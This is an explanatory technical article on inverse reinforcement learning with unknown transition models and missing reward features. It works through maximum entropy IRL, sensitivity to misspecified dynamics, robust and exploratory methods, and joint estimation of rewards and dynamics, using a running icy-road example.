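# Inverse reinforcement learning when the transition model is unknown and the reward features are not given

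## What must an inverse reinforcement learner be given before it can start?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that an agent pursues from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot, and the prediction of taxi routes. The largest published application, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward for route choice to 110 million trips.

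The usual reason for learning a reward is that it is hard to write one down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as their example. A driver weighs following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and lane changes against one another, and Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could state the right weights, although both could drive. Copying an expert's manoeuvres exactly would not work either, because traffic differs on every trip.

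Besides recordings of behaviour, the classical methods require a description of how actions change the world and a list of measurable properties from which to build the reward.

### A decision problem with the reward removed

Most IRL methods describe the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition model T(s′ | s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function r(s,a) scores each step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards along its trajectories, and a policy is optimal if no other policy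 has a higher value.

For example, a driver at a junction can take either of two roads to a goal worth a reward of 10. The short road is icy, and it leads to the goal with probability p = 0.9 and otherwise to a ditch, which is worth d = 0. The long road always leads to the goal, but taking it subtracts 2 from the reward. With no discounting (γ = 1), the short road is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average and the long road is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so an optimal driver always takes the short road.

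In IRL the reward column of this description is blank. An expert, which may be a person, an animal or a program, acts in the MDP, and the learner receives demonstrations: recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. The task is to find a reward that best explains them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* retells the result for an expert whose action in every state carries the label a₁. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a, and r for the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

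(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The inequality therefore requires that replacing a₁ by a for a single step never leads, on average, to better states. Transition probabilities appear in both brackets, so a learner without them cannot check any candidate reward. Many rewards pass the check, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and a penalty on large rewards.

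### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A reward with a separate entry for every state has as many unknowns as there are states, and a handful of demonstrations visits few of them. Abbeel and Ng cut the number of unknowns by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of k known reward features,

r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) = θ₁f₁(s,a) + … + θₖfₖ(s,a).

A reward feature is a measurable property of a state or state-action pair. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane. The learner is given the functions f and estimates only the weights θ.

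The assumption also simplifies the value of a policy. The weights do not vary from step to step, so they can come outside the expectation:

value of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ θ·f(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ·E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories. For given weights θ, these k numbers determine the policy's value. In the junction example, the three features are reaching the goal, ending in the ditch, and using the long road, with weights θ = (10, 0, −2). Always taking the short road gives μ = (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a value of 9, while always taking the long road gives μ = (1, 0, 1) and a value of 8.

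Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under every choice of weights, including the expert's true ones. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and a policy's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then solves the MDP for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. They proved that the algorithm stops after on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee depends on the number of features but does not grow with the number of states.

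The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. If part of the true reward cannot be expressed by the features, the learned policy can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest value of that part. Their grid-world experiment did not test this case, because they generated the true reward from the same 64 blocks of the grid that served as features.

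### Maximum entropy IRL

Many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, can produce the same k feature expectations, so matching the expert's does not determine a single policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by choosing, among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature expectations, the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no assumptions beyond the match.

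The form of this distribution follows in a few lines if every action has a single certain outcome. Let f(ζ) be the feature total along a trajectory ζ, and let f̃ be the average total in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attach a multiplier θᵢ to each feature constraint and a multiplier λ to the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, and hence

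P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

The multipliers serve as reward weights. The partition function Z(θ), which is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model can therefore, in principle, handle an expert who sometimes errs, because it gives poor trajectories a low but nonzero probability.

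For MDPs with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the expression above by the transition probabilities along the trajectory, assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption matters even at the icy junction, where the short road receives weight 0.9e¹⁰ + 0.1e⁰ and the long road e⁸, so the short road has a probability of 87%. If the ditch is disastrous, with d = −100, the short road's average value drops to −1, far below the long road's 8. The formula still gives the short road 87%, because the term for the ditch only shrinks from 0.1 to almost nothing.

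Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the fault to the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the entropy of transitions the agent cannot control. In effect, the formula lets the agent choose a lucky outcome in exchange for a penalty equal to the logarithm of its probability. They illustrate this with a shortcut that succeeds half the time, a small version of an example in Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

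Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey fixed this problem in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). They replaced the entropy of trajectories with causal entropy, which adds up only the randomness of the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent can know at the time. They kept the constraint on feature expectations. For fixed multipliers θ, the problem is then to find the policy that maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its action choices.

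It can be solved backwards from the end. At the last step the policy must maximise Σₐ π(a)[r(a) − log π(a)]. The solution is π(a) proportional to exp r(a), and the maximum it attains is log Σₐ exp r(a). One step earlier the same argument applies, with the immediate reward plus the expected future value in place of r(a). Carried back to the start, this gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

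V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and V(s) is the value of the state. The ordinary Bellman equation, the standard recursion for optimal values, has a maximum over actions in the second line. The log-sum-exponential is a smooth stand-in for that maximum. The resulting policy is the softmax

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

a form that econometricians also use for models of sequential choice. At the junction Q is 9 for the short road and 8 for the long road, so the softmax expert takes the short road with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸), or 73%. With d = −100 the same formula sends the expert down the short road about once in 8,000 trips. Where transitions are certain, the causal version and the 2008 version agree.

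The soft value also differs from the ordinary one in that it increases with the number of good continuations. Ziebart and colleagues describe three routes from A to B with equal reward, two of which share their first stretch. Some earlier methods computed each action's value from the single best continuation and then applied a softmax, which gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the two overlapping routes 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because the log-sum-exponential adds log 2 to the value of the shared stretch to account for its two equally good continuations.

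The learner still has to find θ, and it does so by making the demonstrations as likely as possible. The logarithm of the probability of an expert's action is Q(s,a) − V(s). Add these up along the demonstrations, with discounting, and substitute the soft Bellman equation for Q. Each state's value then enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the value of the starting state s₀. What remains, apart from terms that do not depend on θ, is θ·μ_E − V(s₀), where μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations. The derivative of V(s₀) with respect to θ is the feature expectations of the softmax policy itself. The gradient is therefore

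expert feature expectations − model feature expectations.

Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation is exact only if outcomes in the demonstrations occur in the proportions given by the transition model, so with a small set of demonstrations it is approximate. They also show that the argument applies to a reward that is not linear in its parameters if the derivative of the reward replaces the features, although the maximum entropy justification then no longer holds.

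Suppose a learner at the junction has the correct weights for the goal and the ditch but wrongly gives the long road no penalty, so that θ = (10, 0, 0). It values the short road at 9 and the long road at 10, and its softmax policy takes the long road 73% of the time, while the expert takes it 27% of the time. The gradient for the long-road weight is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, so the next update lowers that weight. The learner cannot tell from the mismatch alone which weight was wrong, and the update also moves the other two, by a tenth as much. The goal's weight goes down and the ditch's goes up because the expert ends in the ditch more often than the model does.

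### Where the transition model and the features enter

One round of maximum entropy IRL consists of the steps below.

| Step | What the learner computes | Needs the transition model? | Needs the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert average | Feature totals, averaged over the demonstrations (once only) | No | Yes |
| Reward | θ·f(s,a) for every state and action | No | Yes |
| Backward value pass | Q, V and the softmax policy, from the last step to the first | Yes | Only through the reward |
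| Forward visitation pass | How often the policy visits each state and takes each action | Yes | No |
| Model average | Visits multiplied by features and added up | Only through the visits | Yes |
| Update | New weights θ, from the difference between the averages | No | No |

The backward pass uses T to average the value of the states that may follow an action. The forward pass starts from the distribution of initial states and pushes it through the policy and the transition model one step at a time:

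Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ Dₜ(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s,a),

where Dₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at time t. The discounted total of these visits, counted for each state-action pair, is the policy's occupancy measure. No such calculation is necessary for the expert's half of the gradient. The world has already drawn the outcomes of the expert's actions, and the learner only has to average what happened. The need for a transition model comes entirely from the other half, which asks how a policy that nobody has yet run would fare.

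Every update changes θ and therefore the policy, so the learner must repeat both passes for each candidate reward. This repeated planning is the inner loop of IRL, and Arora and Doshi identify it as the most computationally demanding part of each iteration. A full transition model has one entry for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 4 million probabilities, and a single sweep of the backward pass uses all of them unless most are zero.

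Ziebart and colleagues designed the method for an application in which the transition model and the reward features were both easy to obtain. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network served as the transition model, with over 300,000 road segments as states. Its transitions were deterministic, since a car that turns left at a junction ends up in the road on the left. A road database supplied 22 feature counts, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. Given the start and end of a trip left out of the training data, the fitted model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75% for an earlier margin-based IRL method and 72% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The result is good evidence that the method works when a reliable map exists, but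 it is little evidence about how the method would perform on a robot arm or a busy motorway, for which nobody can look up the transition probabilities or the right features.

### Incomplete dynamics and incomplete features

Arora and Doshi call the assumption that both inputs are complete "often unrealistic" and define two extended problems. In IRL with incomplete dynamics, the learner knows the probabilities of only some transitions but must still find the reward that best explains the demonstrations. A learner at the junction might know that the long road always reaches the goal, but not the transition probabilities for the ice. In IRL with incomplete features, the transition model is complete but the feature list is not, and the learner must find both the missing features and the function that turns features into reward. If the list at the junction held only "reached the goal" and "used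 the long road", no choice of weights could express how much the expert dislikes the ditch itself.

Each definition relaxes one assumption, so neither covers a learner that lacks both the transition model and the reward features, a common situation in practice. Arora and Doshi remark that the extended problems resemble model-free reinforcement learning, where both are also unknown.

A reinforcement learning method is model-free, in the definition that Rawat and Rust give, if it does not require explicit specification or knowledge of the transition probabilities. Otherwise it is model-based. The standard model-free example is Q-learning. After each observed step from s to s′ with reward r, it adjusts the stored value of the action by a fraction α of the error:

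Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

with the maximum taken over the next action a′. The transition model has disappeared from the formula because the environment itself supplies s′. An agent that drives the icy road again and again, and steadily reduces α, ends up with a value close to 9 without ever forming an estimate of p. A model-based agent would count arrivals, estimate p at about 0.9, and multiply by 10. The difference has consequences for IRL, where the reward changes at every update. An estimate of p serves for any candidate reward, whereas a stored Q-value holds only for the reward under which the agent learned it.

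The distinction between model-free and model-based methods is less clear in practice than in the definition. Rawat and Rust note that most of the successful recent applications run a model-free algorithm inside a simulator. They count these systems as model-based because the simulator is itself a transition model that somebody had to build.

Arora and Doshi's comparison holds well for the transition model but less well for the features. Their survey describes the input to reinforcement learning as a stream of experiences that includes the reward at each step, so a model-free agent can do without reward features. An IRL learner observes states and actions but not rewards, so it has to determine what the reward could depend on.

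## What goes wrong when the transition model is missing or mistaken?

A learner with a wrong transition model can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. At the icy junction, suppose the learner already knows that the goal is worth 10 and that the long road costs 2, and has to infer only d, the value of the ditch. It observes that the expert takes the short road 73% of the time. For a softmax expert, this means that the short road is worth 9, one more than the long road's 8. The learner therefore solves

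10p + (1 − p)d = 9, which gives d = 10 − 1/(1 − p).

The answer depends heavily on p, the probability that the learner assigns to getting through the ice.

| Learner's p | Inferred value of the ditch, d | Predicted short-road trips if p falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 38% |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0 | 5% |
| 0.95 | −10 | 0.03% |

All three learners reproduce the observed 73% exactly, because the error in the reward cancels the error in the model. Watching more choices at the same junction would not expose the mistake, but a change in the road would. If thicker ice lowers the true p to 0.5 and everybody knows the new figure, the expert values the short road at 5 and takes it on about 5% of trips. The learner that previously believed p was 0.8 now values it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 and predicts 38%. Correcting the model but keeping the old reward leads to wrong predictions even on an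 unchanged road. A learner that keeps d = 5 after finding out that p was 0.9 all along predicts 82% instead of the observed 73%.

The reward of a rare outcome is the hardest to infer. An error of 0.01 in p changes d by about 1 when p is near 0.9, but an error of 0.001 changes it by about 10 when p is near 0.99.

Strictly speaking, the p in the equation is the expert's belief. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, distinguish this belief from the real transition model, because an agent can plan well with a wrong model. An expert who has d = 0 but believes p is 0.8 values both roads at 8 and takes each half the time. A learner that uses the true value, 0.9, then solves 9 + 0.1d = 8 and infers d = −10, even though its model of the road is correct.

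### What expert demonstrations leave out

The obvious way to estimate a missing transition model is to count outcomes in the demonstrations. In a hundred trips, the original expert takes the short road about 73 times, and about 7 of those trips end in the ditch. If the learner estimates 1 − p as the number of accidents divided by 73, the formula becomes d = 10 − 73/(number of accidents). Chance could easily produce as few as 4 accidents or as many as 11, which would lead the learner to infer d ≈ −8 or d ≈ +3 respectively.

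A more careful expert provides even less information. When the ditch is worth −100, the softmax expert takes the short road about once in 8,000 trips, so a thousand demonstrations will probably contain no example of what happens on the ice. The learner then cannot separate how likely an accident is from how bad it would be. The short road has a value of −1 if one car in ten slides into a ditch worth −100, or if nine in ten slide into a ditch worth about −2.2, and the expert behaves the same way in both cases.

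Herman and colleagues point out that demonstrations show only "desired behavior in desired states", and therefore often cannot support an accurate transition model. This matters for IRL because it explains a choice by comparing the chosen action with the rejected ones, and the demonstrations contain few or no outcomes of the rejected actions. Learners can look for the missing evidence in additional samples or a simulator, or they can estimate the model jointly with the reward, as Herman and colleagues do.

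### Small model errors without a guaranteed limit

At the junction, an error of 0.1 in p produced an error of 5 in d. The error can be far larger if the learner assumes less about the reward. Let G be the reward for reaching the goal by the short road, which may differ from the reward for reaching it by the long road, and let D be the reward for the ditch. A learner that assumes p = 0.9 can accept any pair (G, D) for which 0.9G + 0.1D = 9, including (10, 0) and (18, −72). If the true probability is 0.8, the first pair gives the short road a value of 8 and the second gives it a value of 0. Other pairs that satisfy the equation can give it any value, even if the true probability is 0.899.

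Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved a general version of this observation. Moving reward between an action's possible next states does not change an optimal, softmax or maximum causal entropy policy if the average reward under the transition model stays the same, so the way the reward is divided among those states cannot be inferred from the policy. Under a different transition model the average does change, so the division can affect the policy.

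Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the assumed transition model differs from the true one at all, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed for any of the three kinds of policy. Since almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, the inferred reward may in the worst case be no closer to the true reward than an unrelated one. In the earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had presumed that similar transition models would lead to rewards with similar optimal policies.

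They illustrate the theorem with a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives +1 for every move with a rightward component and −1 for every move with a leftward one. A second reward could give −1 for a straight move right and +2 for each diagonal move right, with the signs reversed for moves left. On slippery ground, both rewards average +1 for trying to go right, so the agent's behaviour there cannot show which one it has. On firm ground, where every move goes straight, going right earns more under the first reward but less under the second than going left.

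This is a worst-case result, so a single awkward pair of rewards is enough to defeat the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might avoid the problem by restricting the rewards it considers, as long as the true reward is still among them. The first calculation at the junction did this by fixing the goal's worth at 10 on either road, which left only one solution for each p. A short and correct list of reward features has a similar effect. The two missing inputs therefore interact, because a learner that assumes less about the reward is more exposed to errors in its transition model.

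### How much performance a mismatch can cost

A learner that only needs to act well may not need an accurate reward. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, therefore measured lost performance. In their setting, the expert and the learner have the same true reward but act under different transition models, T_E and T_L, as when recordings from one car train another. The learner knows T_L but not T_E. It receives the discounted frequency with which the expert visits each state, and finds the maximum causal entropy policy that produces the same frequencies under T_L. Compared with what it would have learned from an expert acting under T_L, its loss of value is at most

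γ R_max/(1 − γ)² × max ‖T_L(· | s,a) − T_E(· | s,a)‖₁.

R_max is the largest absolute reward in any state. The last factor measures the disagreement between the two models as the sum of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. If the models differ there only by a shift of 0.01 in probability from one next state to another, the sum is 0.02. The term 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is squared because a transition error changes which states are visited at many later steps, and the learner can lose reward at each of them.

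The bound assumes finite sets of states and actions, a reward that depends only on the state, and exact visit frequencies. It also assumes that some policy can reproduce those frequencies under T_L. If an action always succeeds for the expert but fails one time in ten for the learner, there may be no such policy.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, policy values can range from −20 to 20. A 1% shift in probability gives a bound of 7.6, while a 10% shift gives 76, which is more than the full width of that range, 40. The bound is informative only for small mismatches or short horizons.

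A three-state example from the same work shows how the loss arises. One action leads to a good state, with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, with a reward of −1 at every later step. The expert always chooses the good action, but for the expert it fails with probability ε and leads to the bad state. For the learner, the good action never fails. To match the expert's visits to the bad state, the learner therefore has to choose the bad action with probability ε, which loses 2εγ/(1 − γ). Viano and colleagues cite this example as evidence that their bound is tight. The loss grows in proportion to the mismatch, but it has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the bound.

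One remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The algorithm computes how often the learner and opponent together visit each state, adjusts the reward to bring these frequencies closer to the expert's, solves the resulting two-player game, and repeats. After training, the learner acts without the opponent. In the three-state example, setting 1 − α = ε removes the loss completely, because the opponent's moves account for all the accidents and the learner can always choose the good action. But the general bound for the robust method is looser than the one for the standard method, so the theory does not guarantee an improvement in every case.

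Viano and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and in Objectworld, a grid in which the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. They added random jumps to otherwise deterministic moves, with probability up to 0.2 for the expert and 0.1 for the learner. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed closer to a policy computed from the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it guarded against random jumps that did not occur.

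These results depend on a good choice of α. The main comparisons use the best-performing of four values, but a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify that value by comparing performance. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to about half the distance between T_L and a rough estimate of T_E, so a model of the expert's environment still helps, even if it is inaccurate.

### Estimating every reward that fits

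Many rewards explain the same expert even when the transition model is exact, so an analysis of one inferred reward mixes the effect of model error with the learner's way of choosing among them. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, separated the two by studying the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. They showed that its members are exactly the rewards of the form

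r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − ζ(s,a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s].

V can be any function of the state, and it becomes the value of each state under the expert's policy. The nonnegative numbers ζ(s,a) set how far each rejected action falls short. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A learner that puts an estimate T̂ into this formula obtains a slightly different set. For every reward in the true set, Metelli and colleagues found a reward in the estimated set that differs from it, at each state and action, by at most

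ζ(s,a) · 1[the learner wrongly credits the expert with a] + γ |Σₛ′ (T − T̂)(s′ | s,a) V(s′)|.

The term with ζ is the error from misestimating the expert's policy, and it vanishes once the learner has identified one expert action in every state. The term with T − T̂ is the error from the wrong transition model, weighted by the value V of the states whose probabilities are wrong. V can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ) in magnitude, so with γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, moving 1% of the probability from one state to another can change a reward by up to 0.38.

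This result is compatible with the negative theorem of Skalse and Abate because it guarantees only that the estimated set contains a good approximation to the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate asked whether the particular reward that a learner selects must be close to the true one. Which reward the learner selects becomes important when the transitions change, since rewards in the set can then lead to different policies, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) discuss in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

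Metelli and colleagues also calculated how many samples suffice. With S states and A actions, and the same discount factor where the learner collects data and where it uses the reward, the number is of the order of

γ² R_max² S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted error in the optimal action values. Halving it quadruples the number of samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by about 10,000. The calculation assumes a deterministic expert whom the learner can consult in any state, and a known environment in which the learner will use the reward. It also assumes a generative model, meaning that the learner can request a sampled outcome for any state and action at will. At the junction, this would amount to placing a car on the ice as often as needed.

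### Exploring to fill the gaps

Most learners have to reach a state before they can find out what happens there. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an agent facing four paths to different objects. A human adviser would rather have the treasure but recommends the path to a carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. An agent that does not know the paths would conclude that the adviser prefers carrots.

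The AceIRL algorithm counts the transitions and expert actions it has seen and calculates how uncertain the reward still is at each state and action. It uses the estimated transition model to turn these uncertainties into a bound on the error in the final policy. It then chooses an exploration policy that should shrink the bound fastest, considering only policies that could still be optimal. It updates the counts after each batch of episodes and stops when the bound is small enough.

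For tasks of fixed length H, AceIRL needs at most on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, the same order as uniform sampling with a generative model. The guarantee covers finite sets of states and actions. It requires an expert who gives advice in every state the agent reaches, including states the expert would avoid, so a recorded dataset is not enough.

Methods with equal worst-case bounds needed different numbers of samples in the experiments. Lindner and colleagues counted the samples needed to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible policy. In a simulated version of the four paths, with 50 episodes per batch, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples, random exploration about 17,800, and uniform sampling with a generative model 1,900. In two of the three small environments from Metelli and colleagues, random exploration did about as well as AceIRL.

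Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that Lindner and colleagues' accuracy criterion does not properly account for errors in the estimated transitions. They construct cases in which an estimate scores perfectly even though its reward set is far from the true one. Under a stricter criterion, they prove guarantees for a learner that explores and for an offline learner that has only a fixed dataset. Their lower bounds show that no method could achieve these guarantees with many fewer samples.

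The offline algorithm is pessimistic. It keeps the estimated reward from exceeding the true one, so that actions with little data do not look attractive by mistake. The number of episodes it needs grows with a coefficient that compares how often the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data visit each state and action. Data from a careful driver can therefore support conclusions about policies close to that driver's habits, but the coefficient becomes very large for a policy that drives toward the ice.

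Less careful drivers can supply some of the missing evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and those that remain form the feasible set. A new demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink this set if their limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs not seen before, divided by the number of pairs already seen. For example, if 100 pairs have been seen and the new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on new ones, the guarantee requires a limit below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. With sufficient coverage, the method can recover the right set without any near-optimal demonstrator. However, the theory takes the transition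 model as fixed, and a limit set too low can exclude the true reward.

Large state spaces are a further obstacle, because the sample bounds of Metelli and colleagues and of Lindner and colleagues grow in proportion to the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) observe in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set can handle such spaces. They turn to linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features, so this approach again requires someone to supply features.

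## Can the learner estimate the transition model along with the reward?

Few learners can sample the outcome of any action they choose, and many have only a set of recordings. Those with only recordings can still estimate a transition model if they make assumptions about the transitions missing from the recordings. The simplest assumption is that every unfamiliar action leads to a dead end. More elaborate methods assume that different transitions share the same causes, or infer from the expert's choices what the expert expected to happen.

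### Dead ends for unfamiliar actions

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, introduced MWAL, which treats learning from an expert as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the reward weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert's. The learner knows only which features are good and which are bad. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights, and the opponent then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does badly relative to the expert. MWAL requires a transition model, but Syed and Schapire also sketch a version that doesn't need one.

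In that version, the learner counts outcomes in the expert's trajectories and keeps its estimates only for the state-action pairs that the expert visited often. It sends every other pair to a "dead state" that the agent can never leave. At the junction with the disastrous ditch, the expert probably never takes the short road in a thousand trips, so the learner treats that road as leading to the dead state and plans only with the long road. This pessimism does little harm if the learner only has to match the expert's performance, because an expert who rarely takes an action gains little from it.

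The guarantee requires a lot of data. To keep the extra error on the order of ε, the learner can treat a state-action pair as familiar only after the expert has visited it about |S|²/(4ε²) times, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, that is 25 million visits per pair. Syed and Schapire report no experiment with this version. Because the learner's model sends unfamiliar pairs to the dead end, the learner gets a safe policy but no estimate of how bad the ditch is.

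### Transitions with shared components

Bogert and Doshi (2015), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation*, had even less data. Their learner is a robot that watches two other robots patrol the corridors of a building and must then reach a goal without being seen. It watches through an open door, so it can't see most of the patrol route, and the patrollers don't cooperate with it.

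The learner knows where each action is supposed to lead but not how often it fails. Bogert and Doshi assume that an action succeeds when each of several independent components works, so its success probability is a product:

T(intended next state | s,a) = Pr(component 1 works) × Pr(component 2 works) × …

Their components are the left wheel, the right wheel, the navigation software and the grip of the floor. Moving forward uses all four, while turning does not use the wheel on the side the robot turns toward.

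Suppose the learner sees forward moves succeed 81% of the time and left turns 90% of the time. The ratio, 0.81/0.90, gives the left wheel a reliability of 0.9. The reliabilities of the other three components must multiply to 0.9, and many combinations do. The method chooses the combination with the highest total entropy, which gives each component a reliability of about 0.965. A right turn, which the learner has never seen, then has an estimated success rate of 0.9 × 0.965 × 0.965, or 84%. Other combinations would give estimates from 81% to 90%, so the arbitrary choice causes little error in this case.

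In simulation, with 200 runs for each setting, the learner predicted the patrollers' actions better when it could see more of the building and when it watched for longer. It reached the goal unseen in up to 60% of runs. Bogert and Doshi compared it with a learner that already knew the patrollers' rewards. This comparison gives an upper bound but does not measure how much the shared components improve on plain counting. The method also requires somebody to list the components and decide which actions use them.

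### One likelihood for reward and dynamics

Both methods estimate transitions only from what happened after each action, but the expert's choice of action is also evidence about them. Herman (2020), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a household robot. A person shows the robot the way to the couch and always goes around a carpet, because the robot would move slowly on it. The robot therefore observes no transitions on the carpet. If it assumes that the carpet is like the rest of the floor, it concludes that the person likes to be near walls and windows. A more plausible explanation for the detour is that the carpet would slow the robot down.

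Herman and colleagues had already turned this idea into a method in 2016, which they call simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). It has three sets of parameters: reward weights θ_R, parameters θ_A for the transition model T_A that the expert believes in, and parameters θ_T for the real transition model T. Apart from a constant for the starting states, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

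L(θ) = Σ [log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_R, θ_A) + log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ,aₜ; θ_T)],

with the sum taken over every step of every trajectory. The reward and the expert's beliefs together determine the choices, and the real world determines the outcomes.

SERD maximises L by following its gradient. The outcome term is ordinary density estimation. For a softmax expert, the derivative of the choice term with respect to any parameter is

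∂ log π(a | s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s,a′).

A parameter change therefore makes an action more likely if it raises the value of that action by more than the average. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation with respect to a belief parameter gives

∂Q(s,a) = γ Σₛ′ [∂T_A(s′ | s,a)] V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ T_A(s′ | s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′,a′).

The part with ∂T_A is the immediate effect of moving probability towards better or worse next states. The remaining part passes on the effects at later steps. For a reward weight, the feature fᵢ(s,a) replaces the ∂T_A part. The unknown ∂Q appears on both sides of the equation, so the learner starts with a guess and substitutes repeatedly. Herman and colleagues proved that this converges. SERD therefore runs a second iterative calculation inside each round, in addition to the usual inner loop.

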